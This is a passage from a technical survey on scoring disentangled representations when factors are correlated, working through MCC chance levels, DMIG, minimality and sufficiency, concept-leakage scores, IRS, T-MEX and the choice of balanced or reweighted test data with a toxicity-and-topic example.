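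R² can also underestimate the information in a representation when one factor is a function of others. When the encoder left out a factor that was the cube of one it kept, Joshi and colleagues' probe could still predict the missing factor, and R² stayed near 1. When the missing factor was a function of two that the encoder kept, as voltage is of current and resistance, the probe failed to learn the relation, and R² dropped even though no information was missing.

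Extra codes create the opposite problem for MCC, because the matching can raise the score by picking the codes that correlate best with the factors. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of simulated scenes, explicitly keeps only the best-matching codes, as many as there are factors, and computes MCC on them. For example, rotating two independent factors by 45 degrees gave an MCC of 0.71 with two codes. With four codes, at 22.5, 67.5, 112.5 and 157.5 degrees, the MCC is 0.92, although each code still mixes both factors.

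MCC is too low when several codes together describe one factor, as a sine and a cosine describe an angle. Joshi and colleagues found that MCC fell from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to about 0.65 with ten, even though each factor remained fully recoverable. R² can also be too low. It dropped sharply for an encoder that had one good code per factor plus extra codes that were nonlinear mixtures.

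A useful control is an encoder with as many codes as the trained one, where each code is a random weighted sum of the true factors. If the control scores almost as well, the trained encoder's score comes from having many codes to choose from.

### The chance level of MCC

Even codes of pure noise have some correlation with a factor in a finite sample. With $n$ samples, each such correlation is approximately Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$. The chance that it exceeds $t$ standard deviations in size is roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$, so among $m$ codes about $m\,e^{-t^2/2}$ will do so. That number falls to one when $t=\sqrt{2\ln m}$, which puts the largest chance correlation near

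$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}.$$

MCC selects large correlations, so this is also roughly its value for a random encoder when there are many more codes than factors. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) gives the corresponding limit theorem: for independent predictors, $n$ times the largest squared correlation behaves like the largest of $m$ squared standard Gaussians. *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* (Zhang, 2015) proves a bound that also works for small samples, $\sqrt{1-m^{-2/(n-2)}}$. The bound holds for any code distribution if the factor is Gaussian. With 4,096 codes and ten samples, the simple formula gives 1.29, which is impossible for a correlation, while Zhang's bound gives 0.94.

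Joshi and colleagues use the simple formula but turn it into a rule of thumb that MCC is unreliable when $m/n$ exceeds 0.1. This rule is inconsistent with the formula, in which the chance level depends on the number of codes as well as the ratio. Their table gives chance levels of 0.21, 0.30, 0.48 and 0.68 for ratios of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, which are the formula's values for ten codes.

| Codes | Samples at $m/n=0.1$ | Chance level there | Samples needed for a chance level of 0.1 |
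|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.21 | about 460 |
| 64 | 640 | 0.11 | about 830 |
| 4,096 | 40,960 | 0.02 | about 1,660 |
| 65,536 | 655,360 | 0.006 | about 2,220 |

The rule is too lenient for ten codes and far too strict for thousands. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, prove that the largest correlation among all pairs of random variables goes to zero whenever $(\ln m)/n$ does, even if $m/n$ grows without limit. Joshi and colleagues are still right to worry about evaluating language models with a few hundred samples, since the chance level is 0.24 with 4,096 codes and 300 samples.

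Their table also lists observed scores for random encoders of about 0.3, 0.5, 0.83 and 0.95, much higher than the formula predicts. They attribute the gap to approximations that break down in small samples, but that can't be the whole explanation. With ten codes and 20 samples, a factor's best chance correlation averages about 0.42, which a one-to-one matching cannot exceed. A score near 0.83 is closer to what four samples would produce, so the software may have computed MCC only on the fifth of the samples held out for testing probes.

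The ratio $m/n$ does affect R² if the evaluator mistakenly computes it on the probe's own training data. An ordinary linear regression on $m$ noise codes explains, on average, a share $m/(n-1)$ of the variance in its training sample. On new data, its R² is near zero or negative. *I Don't Need u* (2021) also checks MCC on data not used for fitting. It fits a linear map that aligns two representations on half of the test set, then reports MCC separately for each half.

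R² has a different problem in small samples because the probe learns too little. In Joshi and colleagues' tests with five factors, MCC settled by about 100 samples in most settings, while R² needed about 500 when the codes were nonlinear functions of the factors.

### Baselines for noise and for correlation

Joshi and colleagues recommend scoring a random encoder with the same number of codes, samples and factors. They also suggest a constant encoder, but its correlations are undefined because it has no variance. Shuffling the rows of the factor table is often better than either. It breaks the link between codes and factors but preserves the dependence within each group, and that dependence can affect the chance level.

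To account for inflation by correlated factors, which neither noise nor shuffling does, an evaluator can score a shortcut encoder built from the labels, with one factor replaced by a copy of another. With two factors, its MCC is $(1+|\rho|)/2$ and its R² is $(1+\rho^2)/2$. At a correlation of 0.8, the shortcut's MCC is 0.9, so a trained encoder with the same MCC scores no better than one whose output contains no information about toxicity beyond what the topic provides.

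### A checklist

Joshi and colleagues end their study with a checklist. The version below replaces their $m/n$ rule and general preference for R², and adds the shortcut baseline.

1. Decide whether the claim is that each factor has its own code or only that the codes contain the factors. R² from all the codes together can support only the second claim.
2. Compute the correlations between the factors from the labels, then the MCC and R² of a shortcut encoder on the same test set.
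3. Calculate $\sqrt{2\ln m/n}$. To keep it below 0.1, collect more than $200\ln m$ samples. Train probes on separate data, and check that their scores no longer change as the training set grows.
4. Run a random encoder and a shuffled factor table through the same software as the trained encoder. A result far from the calculated chance level may point to an error in the code.
5. Report the full table of correlations and the R² of each factor, as well as the averages. State which correlation MCC uses, whether the matching is one-to-one, and how it treats unmatched factors.
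6. If the numbers of codes and factors differ, compare the encoder with random mixtures of the true factors that have the same number of codes.
7. If possible, repeat the evaluation on data with independent factors, and compute R² from each factor's assigned codes alone, for that factor and for all the others.

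## Using scores built for dependent factors

Information shared between two factors lowers MIG and SAP for good encoders and raises MCC for bad ones. Several groups have tried to design scores that account for this shared information. All of these scores need labelled factors, and all except the niche impurity score give the separate encoder a perfect result on matched data. Their results differ for the mixed and shortcut encoders, and two of them give the shortcut encoder a perfect result.

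### Dependency-aware MIG

MIG subtracts what the second-best code knows about a factor. Watcharasupat and Lerch (2021), in *Evaluation of Latent Space Disentanglement in the Presence of Interdependent Attributes*, keep the subtraction but divide by the gap that a perfect encoder would have. They assume that training has assigned a code $Z_i$ to each factor $Y_i$. The dependency-aware MIG (DMIG) of a factor is

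$$\mathrm{DMIG}(Y_i)=\frac{I(Z_i;Y_i)-I(Z_j;Y_i)}{H(Y_i\,|\,Y_j)},$$

where $Z_j$ is the code with the most information about $Y_i$ apart from $Z_i$, and $Y_j$ is the factor assigned to $Z_j$. If $Z_j$ has no assigned factor, the divisor is $H(Y_i)$, as in MIG.

The separate encoder scores 1 on each factor because its gap and the divisor are both 0.469 bits. The shortcut encoder scores 0 because its codes are identical. The mixed encoder's gap for toxicity is a full bit because its second code carries no information about toxicity. Dividing by 0.469 gives 2.13, so the score can exceed 1. Watcharasupat and Lerch warn about values above 1 only for continuous variables, whose entropies can be negative, but every variable here is binary. The divisor is the gap when the other code represents its own factor exactly, and the gap is larger if that code represents its factor less well. The score's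 upper limit is $H(Y_i)/H(Y_i|Y_j)$, which is 2.13 when the labels agree in 90% of texts and 12.4 when they agree in 99%.

For topic, the mixed encoder's assigned code carries no information and the toxicity code carries 0.531 bits, so the DMIG is −1.13. The average over both factors is a plausible-looking 0.5 because two extreme values partly cancel. Evaluators should report the values separately, since only the negative one shows that the topic code has failed.

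The three encoders come out in the right order because each factor has a fixed code. The new divisor doesn't affect the order, since with two factors and two codes, each factor's divisor is the same for every encoder. If the evaluator instead used the best code for each factor, as ordinary MIG does, and divided by 0.469, the mixed encoder would score 1.63 and beat the separate one.

The evidence for DMIG is one experiment on recorded musical notes. Watcharasupat and Lerch trained a VAE with 512 codes and tied two of them to brightness and depth, which are strongly correlated qualities of a sound. MIG stayed around 0.01 during training, even though rank correlations showed that the codes had learned to follow their attributes. Most of this learning took place before DMIG reached 1, so its scale was easier to read than MIG's. The two scores were almost proportional to each other, as expected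 when the divisor is constant. DMIG is also undefined when one factor determines another, because the divisor is then zero.

### Minimality and sufficiency

Almudévar and Ortega drop the subtraction and compute two separate shares. After dividing the codes into bins, they define

$$m_{ij}=\frac{I(Z_j;Y_i)}{H(Z_j)},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{I(Z_j;Y_i)}{H(Y_i)}.$$

Minimality, $m_{ij}$, is the share of the code's information that concerns the factor. Sufficiency, $s_{ij}$, is the share of the factor's information that the code captures. The evaluator computes the whole encoder's minimality by taking each code's highest $m_{ij}$ across factors and averaging over codes. For sufficiency, the evaluator takes each factor's highest $s_{ij}$ across codes and averages over factors.

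| Matched data | Separate | Mixed | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimality, first code | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimality, second code | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Minimality** | **1** | **0.5** | **1** |
| Sufficiency, toxicity | 1 | 1 | 0.531 |
| Sufficiency, topic | 1 | 0.531 | 1 |
| **Sufficiency** | **1** | **0.766** | **0.766** |

The shortcut encoder has a minimality of 1 at every level of correlation, because each of its codes contains only topic. The missing information lowers its sufficiency, but only slightly when the correlation is strong. At 99% agreement, its sufficiency is 0.96.

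A fault can also lower minimality without lowering sufficiency. An encoder that returns $2A+B$ as both codes has a minimality of 0.68, but its sufficiency is 1 because either code determines both factors. An evaluator therefore needs both scores, and preferably the full table of $m_{ij}$. In that table, the shortcut encoder's supposed toxicity code has a minimality of only 0.531 with respect to toxicity.

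Almudévar and Ortega tested the scores on the same artificial encoders they used for MIG, SAP and DCI, with four five-valued factors. They required a score to reach its maximum for a perfect encoder at any level of dependence, and to rise with dependence for encoders that partly mix the factors. Only minimality and sufficiency met both requirements. In another test, they kept the factors independent and added increasing amounts of irrelevant noise to each code. Only minimality fell, while sufficiency correctly stayed the same because the noise did not hide the factors.

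To test the scores on trained networks, Almudévar and Ortega combined six architectures with six training methods, giving 36 encoders for each of dSprites, MPI3D and Shapes3D. They then made the factors dependent by correlating one, two or three pairs, or by making one factor depend on all the others. Across the encoders, they calculated each score's rank correlation with two measures of usefulness.

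- **Accuracy.** A random forest predicted each factor from a single code after training on 1,000 samples. With independent factors, sufficiency had the highest rank correlation with accuracy, and most other scores also did fairly well. As dependence grew, sufficiency kept its rank correlation while those of the other scores fell sharply.
- **Interventional robustness.** This measures whether a code stays still when other factors change. Minimality had a strong positive rank correlation with it on all three data sets and at every level of dependence. Most other scores had weak or negative ones, even with independent factors.

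These results follow partly from the experiment's design. Sufficiency measures the information in the best single code, and the accuracy test measures how well a single code predicts a factor. Minimality and interventional robustness are both higher when a code follows one factor, and neither drops when a factor is missing. The encoders also stayed the same as the dependence changed, so the experiment provides little evidence about encoders trained on correlated data.

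Minimality also has a problem with continuous codes. Suppose a code rates toxicity from 0 to 1, and its values fill 20 bins evenly. The code's entropy is 4.32 bits, and at most 1 bit can be about a yes-or-no label, so its minimality cannot exceed 0.23. All the finer detail counts as irrelevant, even if it correctly measures severity. Almudévar and Ortega found that the number of bins hardly mattered in their artificial test, but the codes in that test took a limited number of values. They also note that binning becomes impractical when a factor needs a group of codes, because the number of bins grows exponentially with the size of the group.

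### The oracle impurity score

Researchers who study concept bottleneck models have also worked on this problem. These models first predict named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, from an input, and then predict a label, such as the species, from those concepts alone. Users can read and correct the concepts, but this works only if each code contains its own concept and no extra information. Researchers in this field call such extra information impurity or leakage.

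Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, compare what each code predicts with what the true label predicts. If topic predicts toxicity well, then a good topic code should predict toxicity equally well, and no better. The evaluator trains a small neural network to predict each concept $j$ from each code $i$ and records the AUC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher prediction than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. The evaluator then does the same with the true labels in place of the codes. If $\pi(Z)$ and $\pi(Y)$ are the two $k\times k$ tables of AUCs, the oracle impurity score (OIS) is

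$$\mathrm{OIS}=\frac{2}{k}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(\pi(Z)_{ij}-\pi(Y)_{ij}\big)^2}.$$

It runs from 0 for a pure representation to 1.

In the running example, each true label predicts itself with an AUC of 1 and the other label with an AUC of 0.9. The separate encoder's codes give the same AUCs, so its OIS is 0. The mixed encoder's second code predicts both concepts with an AUC of 0.5, whereas the topic label predicts them with AUCs of 0.9 and 1, so the mixed encoder's OIS is $\sqrt{0.4^2+0.5^2}=0.64$.

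The shortcut encoder's first code predicts toxicity with an AUC of 0.9 instead of 1, and topic with an AUC of 1 instead of 0.9. Its OIS is only $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.1^2}=0.14$. If the labels agree in a fraction $q$ of texts, the OIS is $\sqrt2\,(1-q)$, which is 0.71 on balanced data and 0.014 at 99% agreement. When the correlation is high, the shortcut encoder therefore looks almost pure, even though its output contains no toxicity code.

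Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues show the score's main strength with five weakly correlated binary concepts. Each pure code lay anywhere between 0.95 and 1 if its concept was present, and anywhere between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. The impure codes used the same ranges but divided each into 16 slots, and the slot recorded the values of the other four concepts, so any single impure code determined all five.

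| Score, in % | Pure codes | Impure codes |
|---|---|---|
| OIS (lower is better) | 4.7 | 22.6 |
| SAP | 48.7 | 48.8 |
| MIG | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| DCI disentanglement | 99.99 | 99.50 |

MIG, SAP and DCI did not detect a severe fault. Minimality with 20 equal bins would not detect it either, because each of the two ranges fits into a single bin. The OIS rose, but by much less than it should have, because the network used to compute it recovered only part of the hidden information. The true concepts predict each other with an AUC of about 0.58, so a probe that decoded the slots perfectly would have produced an OIS of about 75%.

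OIS also detected a problem that concept accuracy missed. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave dSprites images background colours that matched the class with 75% probability. A model trained on these images still recognised the concepts when the colours were removed, but it predicted the class poorly. Its OIS was higher than that of a model trained on plain images, which fits their explanation that its concept codes had also stored the background.

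The score is described as robust to correlation because it ranked several kinds of model in the same order on uncorrelated and highly correlated data. This is limited evidence of robustness, since a ranking can stay the same while the score of a shortcut shrinks towards zero.

### Niche impurity

A concept can also be spread over several codes, each containing little information about it. The niche impurity score (NIS), from the same work, is meant to detect this. For each concept, the evaluator sets aside its niche, the codes whose correlation with the concept exceeds a threshold, and trains a classifier to predict the concept from the remaining codes. The score is the average AUC over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1, and its ideal value is 0.5, which is chance level.

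This score does not handle dependent factors well. Suppose the evaluator trains a new classifier on the remaining codes at each threshold. The separate encoder's topic code has a correlation of 0.8 with toxicity. At thresholds below 0.8, both codes are in the niche, so the classifier has no inputs and its AUC is 0.5. At higher thresholds, the topic code is outside the niche and predicts toxicity with an AUC of 0.9. The result is $0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.9=0.58$ for each concept. The same calculation gives 0.55 for the mixed encoder and 0.54 for the shortcut, so the only good encoder gets the worst score. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead train one classifier on all the codes and mask some of its inputs, so the result depends on how that classifier distributed its weights.

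Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) criticise both the OIS and the NIS in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. They computed the scores for "hard" concept bottleneck models, whose final classifier receives only zeros and ones and is trained separately from the concepts. These models cannot leak by construction, but their OIS was as high as that of some models with substantial leakage. Repeated evaluations of the same model gave very different values, because each evaluation trains new networks. The NIS was very high for hard models and tended to fall as leakage rose.

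### Leakage scores from 2025

Parisini and colleagues propose two replacements based on mutual information. Interconcept leakage asks whether two codes share more information than the concepts they stand for:

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij}=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{I(Z_i;Z_j)}{\sqrt{H(Z_i)H(Z_j)}}-\frac{I(Y_i;Y_j)}{\sqrt{H(Y_i)H(Y_j)}}\right).$$

Concepts-task leakage asks whether a code knows more about the final label $L$ than its concept does:

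$$\mathrm{CTL}_{i}=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{I(Z_i;L)-I(Y_i;L)}{H(L)}\right).$$

The running example has no final label, so only interconcept leakage applies. The separate encoder scores 0. The shortcut encoder's codes share 1 bit and the true concepts share 0.531 bits, so it scores 0.469, which indicates the problem much more clearly than its OIS of 0.14. At 99% agreement, this score also falls, to 0.08. The mixed encoder's codes share no information, so the difference is −0.531, which the formula raises to 0. The mixed encoder therefore gets the same score as the separate encoder, even though it mixes factors in a way that makes its codes more independent, which training with an independent prior encourages. Reporting the difference without the cut-off at zero would reveal the problem.

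To check their leakage scores, Parisini and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones and recorded how much accuracy the model lost compared with a final classifier trained on the true concepts. Two models had perfect concept and label accuracy on images from Shapes3D. After the replacement, the first lost no accuracy and the second lost 67 percentage points, so the second model's final classifier must have relied on something other than the concepts. The leakage scores distinguished the two models, but the OIS varied too much to do so.

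Across many models, they then correlated each score with this loss of accuracy. The first three rows below use synthetic data with weakly and strongly dependent concepts.

| Data | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table, weak / strong | 0.75 / 0.54 | 0.69 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.27 |
| dSprites, weak / strong | 0.83 / 0.67 | 0.68 / 0.48 | 0.70 / 0.55 |
| Shapes3D, weak / strong | 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.86 / 0.69 | 0.82 / 0.70 |
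| Bird photographs | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

Concepts-task leakage had a higher correlation than the OIS in all eight settings, but interconcept leakage did so in only five. Parisini and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they say that both scores systematically outperform the OIS. All three scores were less informative when the concepts were strongly dependent.

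When a score subtracts one amount of information from another, a gain can cancel a loss. If a code loses 0.3 bits that its concept carries about the label and gains 0.3 bits about the label from elsewhere, concepts-task leakage is zero. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by conditioning on the true concepts. It measures $I(L;Z|Y)$, the information that the codes add about the label once the concepts are known. If toxicity is the only concept and topic replaces the label, this is the factors-invariance condition.

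Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage by training two classifiers to predict the label, one from the true concepts and one from the concepts and the codes together. Their estimate is the difference between the two classifiers' average log losses. On synthetic data with 30 known levels of leakage, the estimates mostly rose as leakage rose, and boosted trees gave the most reliable results. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, so small values need caution.

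The older impurity scores are still in use. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, report that their training method lowered the OIS of a standard model on bird photographs from 4.69 to 2.00. However, their figures for the standard model (OIS 4.69 ± 0.43, NIS 66.25 ± 2.31) are identical to those Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave for their hand-built pure codes. The baseline would need to be measured again before anyone relies on the improvement.

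### The interventional robustness score

Averages over the data give little weight to the rare texts that reveal a shortcut, so one alternative is to look for the largest error. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a concept prediction depends on irrelevant parts of the input, such as the background of an image. One of its tests compares an example with others in the data that have the same value of the concept, and records the largest change in the prediction.

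In the running example, this test gives 0 for the separate encoder and 0.5 for the other two, however strong the correlation, as long as the data contain the rare combinations. But a single mislabelled text can produce the same result.

The interventional robustness score (IRS) of Suter and colleagues also looks for the largest change, but it compares averages instead of single examples. To score code $Z_j$ for factor $Y_i$, the evaluator sets $Y_i$ to a value $y_i$ and calculates the code's average. Setting the other factors to values $\tilde y$ as well shifts the average by

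$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}[Z_j\,|\,do(y_i)]-\mathbb{E}[Z_j\,|\,do(y_i,\tilde y)]\,\Big|,$$

where $do$ marks a value that someone sets. The evaluator finds the largest shift over all $\tilde y$, averages it over the values of $Y_i$, and divides by the largest shift that is possible when no factor is held fixed. The score is 1 minus this ratio.

Both of the separate encoder's codes score 1. The shortcut encoder's codes also score 1 if the evaluator matches each code with its best factor, because both are perfectly stable while topic is fixed. Like minimality, the score then can't distinguish the two encoders. If the evaluator requires the first code to represent toxicity, that code scores 0.

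Suppose the topic is set to politics. The mixed encoder's second code then averages 0.5, because half of all texts are toxic. Setting toxicity as well moves the code to 0 or 1, a shift of 0.5. With nothing fixed, the code averages 0.1 on matched data and can move to 1, a shift of 0.9. The code therefore scores $1-0.5/0.9=0.44$. On balanced data, the code averages 0.5 with nothing fixed, so the largest shift is also 0.5 and the score is 0. Interventions remove the correlation from the numerator, but the denominator uses the ordinary average, which still depends on it.

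Under Suter and colleagues' causal assumptions, the evaluator can reweight ordinary data instead of intervening, and their algorithm does this in time proportional to the number of samples. Strong correlation makes the estimates less precise. In the running example, the 50 toxic cooking texts get half the weight in the average for cooking. A balanced set of the same size would have 250 such texts, and the random error of their mean would be less than half as large. Because the score uses the largest shift, an error in one rare combination can determine the result.

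The IRS is best suited to data sets whose factors share a common cause but do not affect each other. One example is *CANDLE*, an image data set in which the scene influences several factors. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) uses the IRS for these images but not for its physics data, where some factors cause others.

### T-MEX

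The test-based measurement exclusivity score (T-MEX) of Yao and colleagues allows factors to cause each other. The evaluator first writes down which factors each code should measure, using a theorem or the needs of a later task. In the running example, the first code should measure toxicity only and the second topic only. For every pair of a code and a factor, a statistical test then checks whether the two are independent given all the other factors. If the test rejects independence, the evaluator records a link. T-MEX is the number of pairs for which the recorded links differ from the expected ones:

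$$\text{T-MEX}=\sum_{j}\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}\big(V_{ji}\neq \hat W_{ji}\big).$$

$V_{ji}$ is 1 if code $j$ should measure factor $i$, and $\hat W_{ji}$ is 1 if the test finds a link between them.

| Link found by an ideal test | Separate | Mixed | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| First code and toxicity (expected) | yes | yes | no |
| First code and topic (not expected) | no | no | yes |
| Second code and toxicity (not expected) | no | yes | no |
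| Second code and topic (expected) | yes | yes | yes |
| **T-MEX** | **0** | **1** | **2** |

With an ideal test, these values are the same at any correlation below 1. T-MEX exposes the shortcut encoder because the evaluator must state what each code should measure before seeing the results. The best-match rule in minimality lets the evaluator relabel the toxicity code as a second topic code.

Real tests make errors. If a test wrongly reports a link with probability $\alpha$ and finds a true link with probability at least $\beta$, Yao and colleagues show that a perfect encoder has an expected T-MEX of at most

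$$\alpha\times(\text{pairs with no expected link})+(1-\beta)\times(\text{pairs with an expected link}).$$

If a correct encoder has two codes, each linked to a different one of two factors, its expected T-MEX is 0.1 when $\alpha=0.05$ and the tests never miss a link. With ten codes and ten factors, it is 4.5, so a T-MEX of 4 would not be a reason to reject an encoder. Yao and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple tests when the tests all use the same data.

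In Yao and colleagues' simulation with three dependent factors, the good code for the first factor had an average T-MEX of 0.12 over 50 data sets, close to the 0.1 expected from false alarms. The spoiled copy, which had looked better separated when measured by $R^2$, averaged 2.00, and a code from an insufficiently trained model averaged 1.18. They then used each code to adjust for the first factor while estimating the effect of one observed variable on another, and codes with a higher T-MEX led to more biased estimates.

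Yao and colleagues also tested T-MEX on videos from a randomised experiment, in which researchers exposed some ants to a chemical and recorded whether the ants groomed each other. A good code should record grooming and carry no further information about the exposure. The team computed T-MEX for 2,400 models. Among those with a classification accuracy above 80%, models with a T-MEX of 1 gave more biased estimates of the treatment effect than models with a T-MEX of 0 (p = 0.0047). This test involved one code and two variables, which made it much easier than evaluating a representation with many codes.

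T-MEX counts wrong links but does not measure their size. A toxicity code that contains a trace of topic gets the same result as one that contains a lot, provided the test detects both. Trained encoders are rarely perfectly pure, so with a large enough sample the test will find extra links in almost any of them. T-MEX also ignores lost information. A very noisy toxicity code with no trace of topic would pass as long as the test could still detect its link with toxicity. An evaluator should therefore also report the strength of each link and the sufficiency of each code.

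Strong correlation has the opposite effect and hides links, because one factor varies little once the other is fixed. For a linear test on noisy codes, the number of samples needed to detect a weak link is proportional to $1/(1-\rho^2)$. At a correlation of 0.8, the test needs 2.8 times as many samples as it would for independent factors, and at 0.98 (99% agreement) it needs about 25 times as many. With too few samples, the test misses a bad encoder's unexpected links, and T-MEX is too low.

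### What each score needs and misses

None of these scores requires the evaluator to change a factor in the data, but the IRS relies on assumptions instead of interventions. In the table, "assignment" means a list of which code should represent which factor.

| Score | Labels needed | Interventions needed | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMIG | factors and an assignment | no | factors that another code represents as well or better | irrelevant information in a code; opposite errors cancel in the average |
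| Minimality | factors | no | codes that mix factors or contain irrelevant detail | missing factors; detail finer than the bins |
| Sufficiency | factors | no | factors that no single code captures | other factors in the same code; missing factors if the correlation is high |
| OIS | concepts and an assignment | no | codes that predict other concepts better or worse than the true label does | shortcuts if the correlation is high; information the probe cannot read |
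| NIS | concepts | no | concepts spread over several codes | the difference between spreading and ordinary correlation |
| Interconcept leakage | concepts and an assignment | no | codes that share more information than their concepts | mixing that makes codes more independent |
| Concepts-task leakage | concepts, an assignment and the final label | no | codes that know more about the label than their concepts do | leakage offset by a poorly learned concept |
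| $I(L;Z\mid Y)$ | concepts and the final label | no | any information about the label beyond the concepts | mixing that does not help predict the label |
| IRS | all factors | no, if factors do not cause each other and all combinations occur | codes that respond to a second factor | missing factors, unless the evaluator fixes an assignment |
| T-MEX | all factors and the expected links | no | missing and unexpected links | the size of a fault; lost information; weak links if the correlation is high |

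## Choosing test data and finding mixed pairs in trained models

Most of these scores can change with the test data even if the encoder stays the same, so evaluators have to choose the test data as carefully as the score. They can test on the correlated data as they are, balance them by discarding or reweighting examples, or make new examples by changing one factor at a time.

### The cost of balancing and reweighting

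The running example has only 50 toxic cooking texts and 50 harmless political ones, so a balanced subset can contain at most 50 texts of each kind, or 200 in all. The evaluator has to discard the other 800.

Reweighting keeps every text but counts the rare ones more heavily. Each of the four kinds should have a quarter of the total weight, so a common text gets a weight of 0.25/450 and a rare one gets 0.25/50, which is nine times as much. Uneven weights make an average less precise. *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) gives Kish's standard formula for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative:

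$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1}{900\,(0.25/450)^2+100\,(0.25/50)^2}=360.$$

If the labels agree in a share $q$ of $n$ texts, the balanced subset has $2n(1-q)$ texts and the effective sample size is $4nq(1-q)$. At 99% agreement, 1,000 texts give a balanced subset of 20 texts or an effective sample size of about 40.

Reweighting often helps less than these numbers suggest. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for reweighting survey samples, notes that Kish's formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. That assumption fails here, because a classifier that relies on the correlation makes most of its mistakes on the rare texts. If it is wrong on 4% of the common texts and 40% of the rare ones, the standard error of its balanced error rate is 2.6 percentage points with the 200-text subset and 2.5 points with reweighting. Nearly all the uncertainty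 comes from the 100 rare texts, which both methods use. Labelling another 50 texts of each rare kind would reduce the standard error of the reweighted estimate to 1.8 points.

Copying the rare texts until all four kinds are equally common adds no information. It can also do harm if the evaluator trains a probe, because copies of one text may end up in both the training and test data. The evaluator should split the data before copying any texts.

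Small balanced sets also make the scores unstable. Locatello and colleagues computed several disentanglement scores twice for the same models. The two runs ranked the models similarly when each used 10,000 examples, but much less so with 100. Repeating the evaluation on several balanced subsets understates this uncertainty, since every subset contains the same 100 rare texts. It is better to resample the original 1,000 texts with replacement and balance each new sample.

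If the data contain no toxic cooking texts, neither method works, because there are none to include in the subset or to reweight. The evaluator then has to find or create some.

### Which question the test data answer

Some studies also use a reversed test set, in which the correlation has the opposite sign. In the running example, the labels would agree in 10% of the texts.

| Test data | Question | Yield from 1,000 texts | If a rare combination is missing |
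|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | How well do the codes work on data like the training data? | 1,000 texts | possible, but uninformative about that combination |
| Balanced subset | Does a code follow its factor when the other factor gives no hint? | 200 texts | impossible |
| Reweighted | Same as for a balanced subset | effective sample of 360 | impossible |
| Reversed | How much do results suffer if the correlation changes sign? | 111 texts | impossible |
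| Interventional | Does a code change when someone changes one factor of an example? | as many as someone can make | possible |

The choice can decide which model comes out best. For the celebrity photographs in which most men smiled and most women did not, Funke and colleagues report separate error rates for each combination of sex and smiling. The correlation in the training data was 0.8, as in the running example. Weighting their error rates by the running example's proportions gives these averages:

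| Average error | Ordinary training | Independent codes | Conditionally independent codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8% | 25% | 10% |
| Balanced | 23% | 22% | 16% |
| Reversed | 37% | 19% | 21% |

A different method does best in each row. The ordinary classifier is the best choice for someone who only wants to label more photographs from the same source. The balanced row is the best guide to separation, because neither factor helps to predict the other. Using the reversed row alone would favour the independent codes, even though they make by far the most errors on matched data. Publishing the error rate for each combination lets readers calculate any of these averages. Readers can't calculate MIG or DCI this way, so the evaluator has to recompute them from the balanced or weighted data.

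Balancing removes dependence only between the labels that the evaluator balances. If toxic political texts are mostly threats and toxic cooking texts are mostly insults, they still differ in this way after the evaluator balances topic and toxicity.

### Changing one factor at a time

Interventions avoid both problems if they change only one factor. In a simulated data set such as Shapes3D, the evaluator can look up the image that differs in one factor. For text, someone has to write the changed version, for example by rewriting a toxic political comment as an equally toxic comment about cooking.

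*Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes a test based on such changes. The evaluator trains a small probe to predict one factor, applies a controlled transformation that changes another, and measures how much worse the probe performs. If an editor changes the topic of every text in the running example, a toxicity probe that uses the first code stays at 100% accuracy with the separate encoder but falls from 90% to 10% with the shortcut encoder.

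The result depends on which codes the probe reads. A decision tree that reads both of the mixed encoder's codes can still predict the topic after an editor changes the tone, so the test would miss the mixing. Recording how each code changes would reveal it.

Rewriting can also introduce new differences, such as a change in length or vocabulary, and an encoder may respond to those instead. For some factors, changing one alone may not make sense. In the 2025 framework's example, a dog's breed and colour are not strictly separable in natural data. An edited photograph may show a dog unlike any that exists, and a drop in accuracy could mean only that the image is unfamiliar.

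### A large study of trained encoders

The encoders in the running example mix factors by design. Träuble and colleagues established that standard methods produce similar mixing when they learn from correlated data. Their study covers 4,260 models and five data sets, each with one correlated pair of factors:

- Shapes3D with object size and viewing angle
- Shapes3D with object colour and object size
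- Shapes3D with object colour and viewing angle
- dSprites with orientation and horizontal position
- MPI3D with the two joints of the robotic arm

With both factors scaled to run from 0 to 1, they drew training images with probability

$$p(c_1,c_2)\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{(c_1-c_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

and sampled all the other factors uniformly. A small $\sigma$ keeps the two values close together. The study used $\sigma$ values of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and also uncorrelated data for three of the five pairs. For factors with many evenly spaced values, these settings correspond to linear correlations of about 0.16, 0.40 and 0.77.

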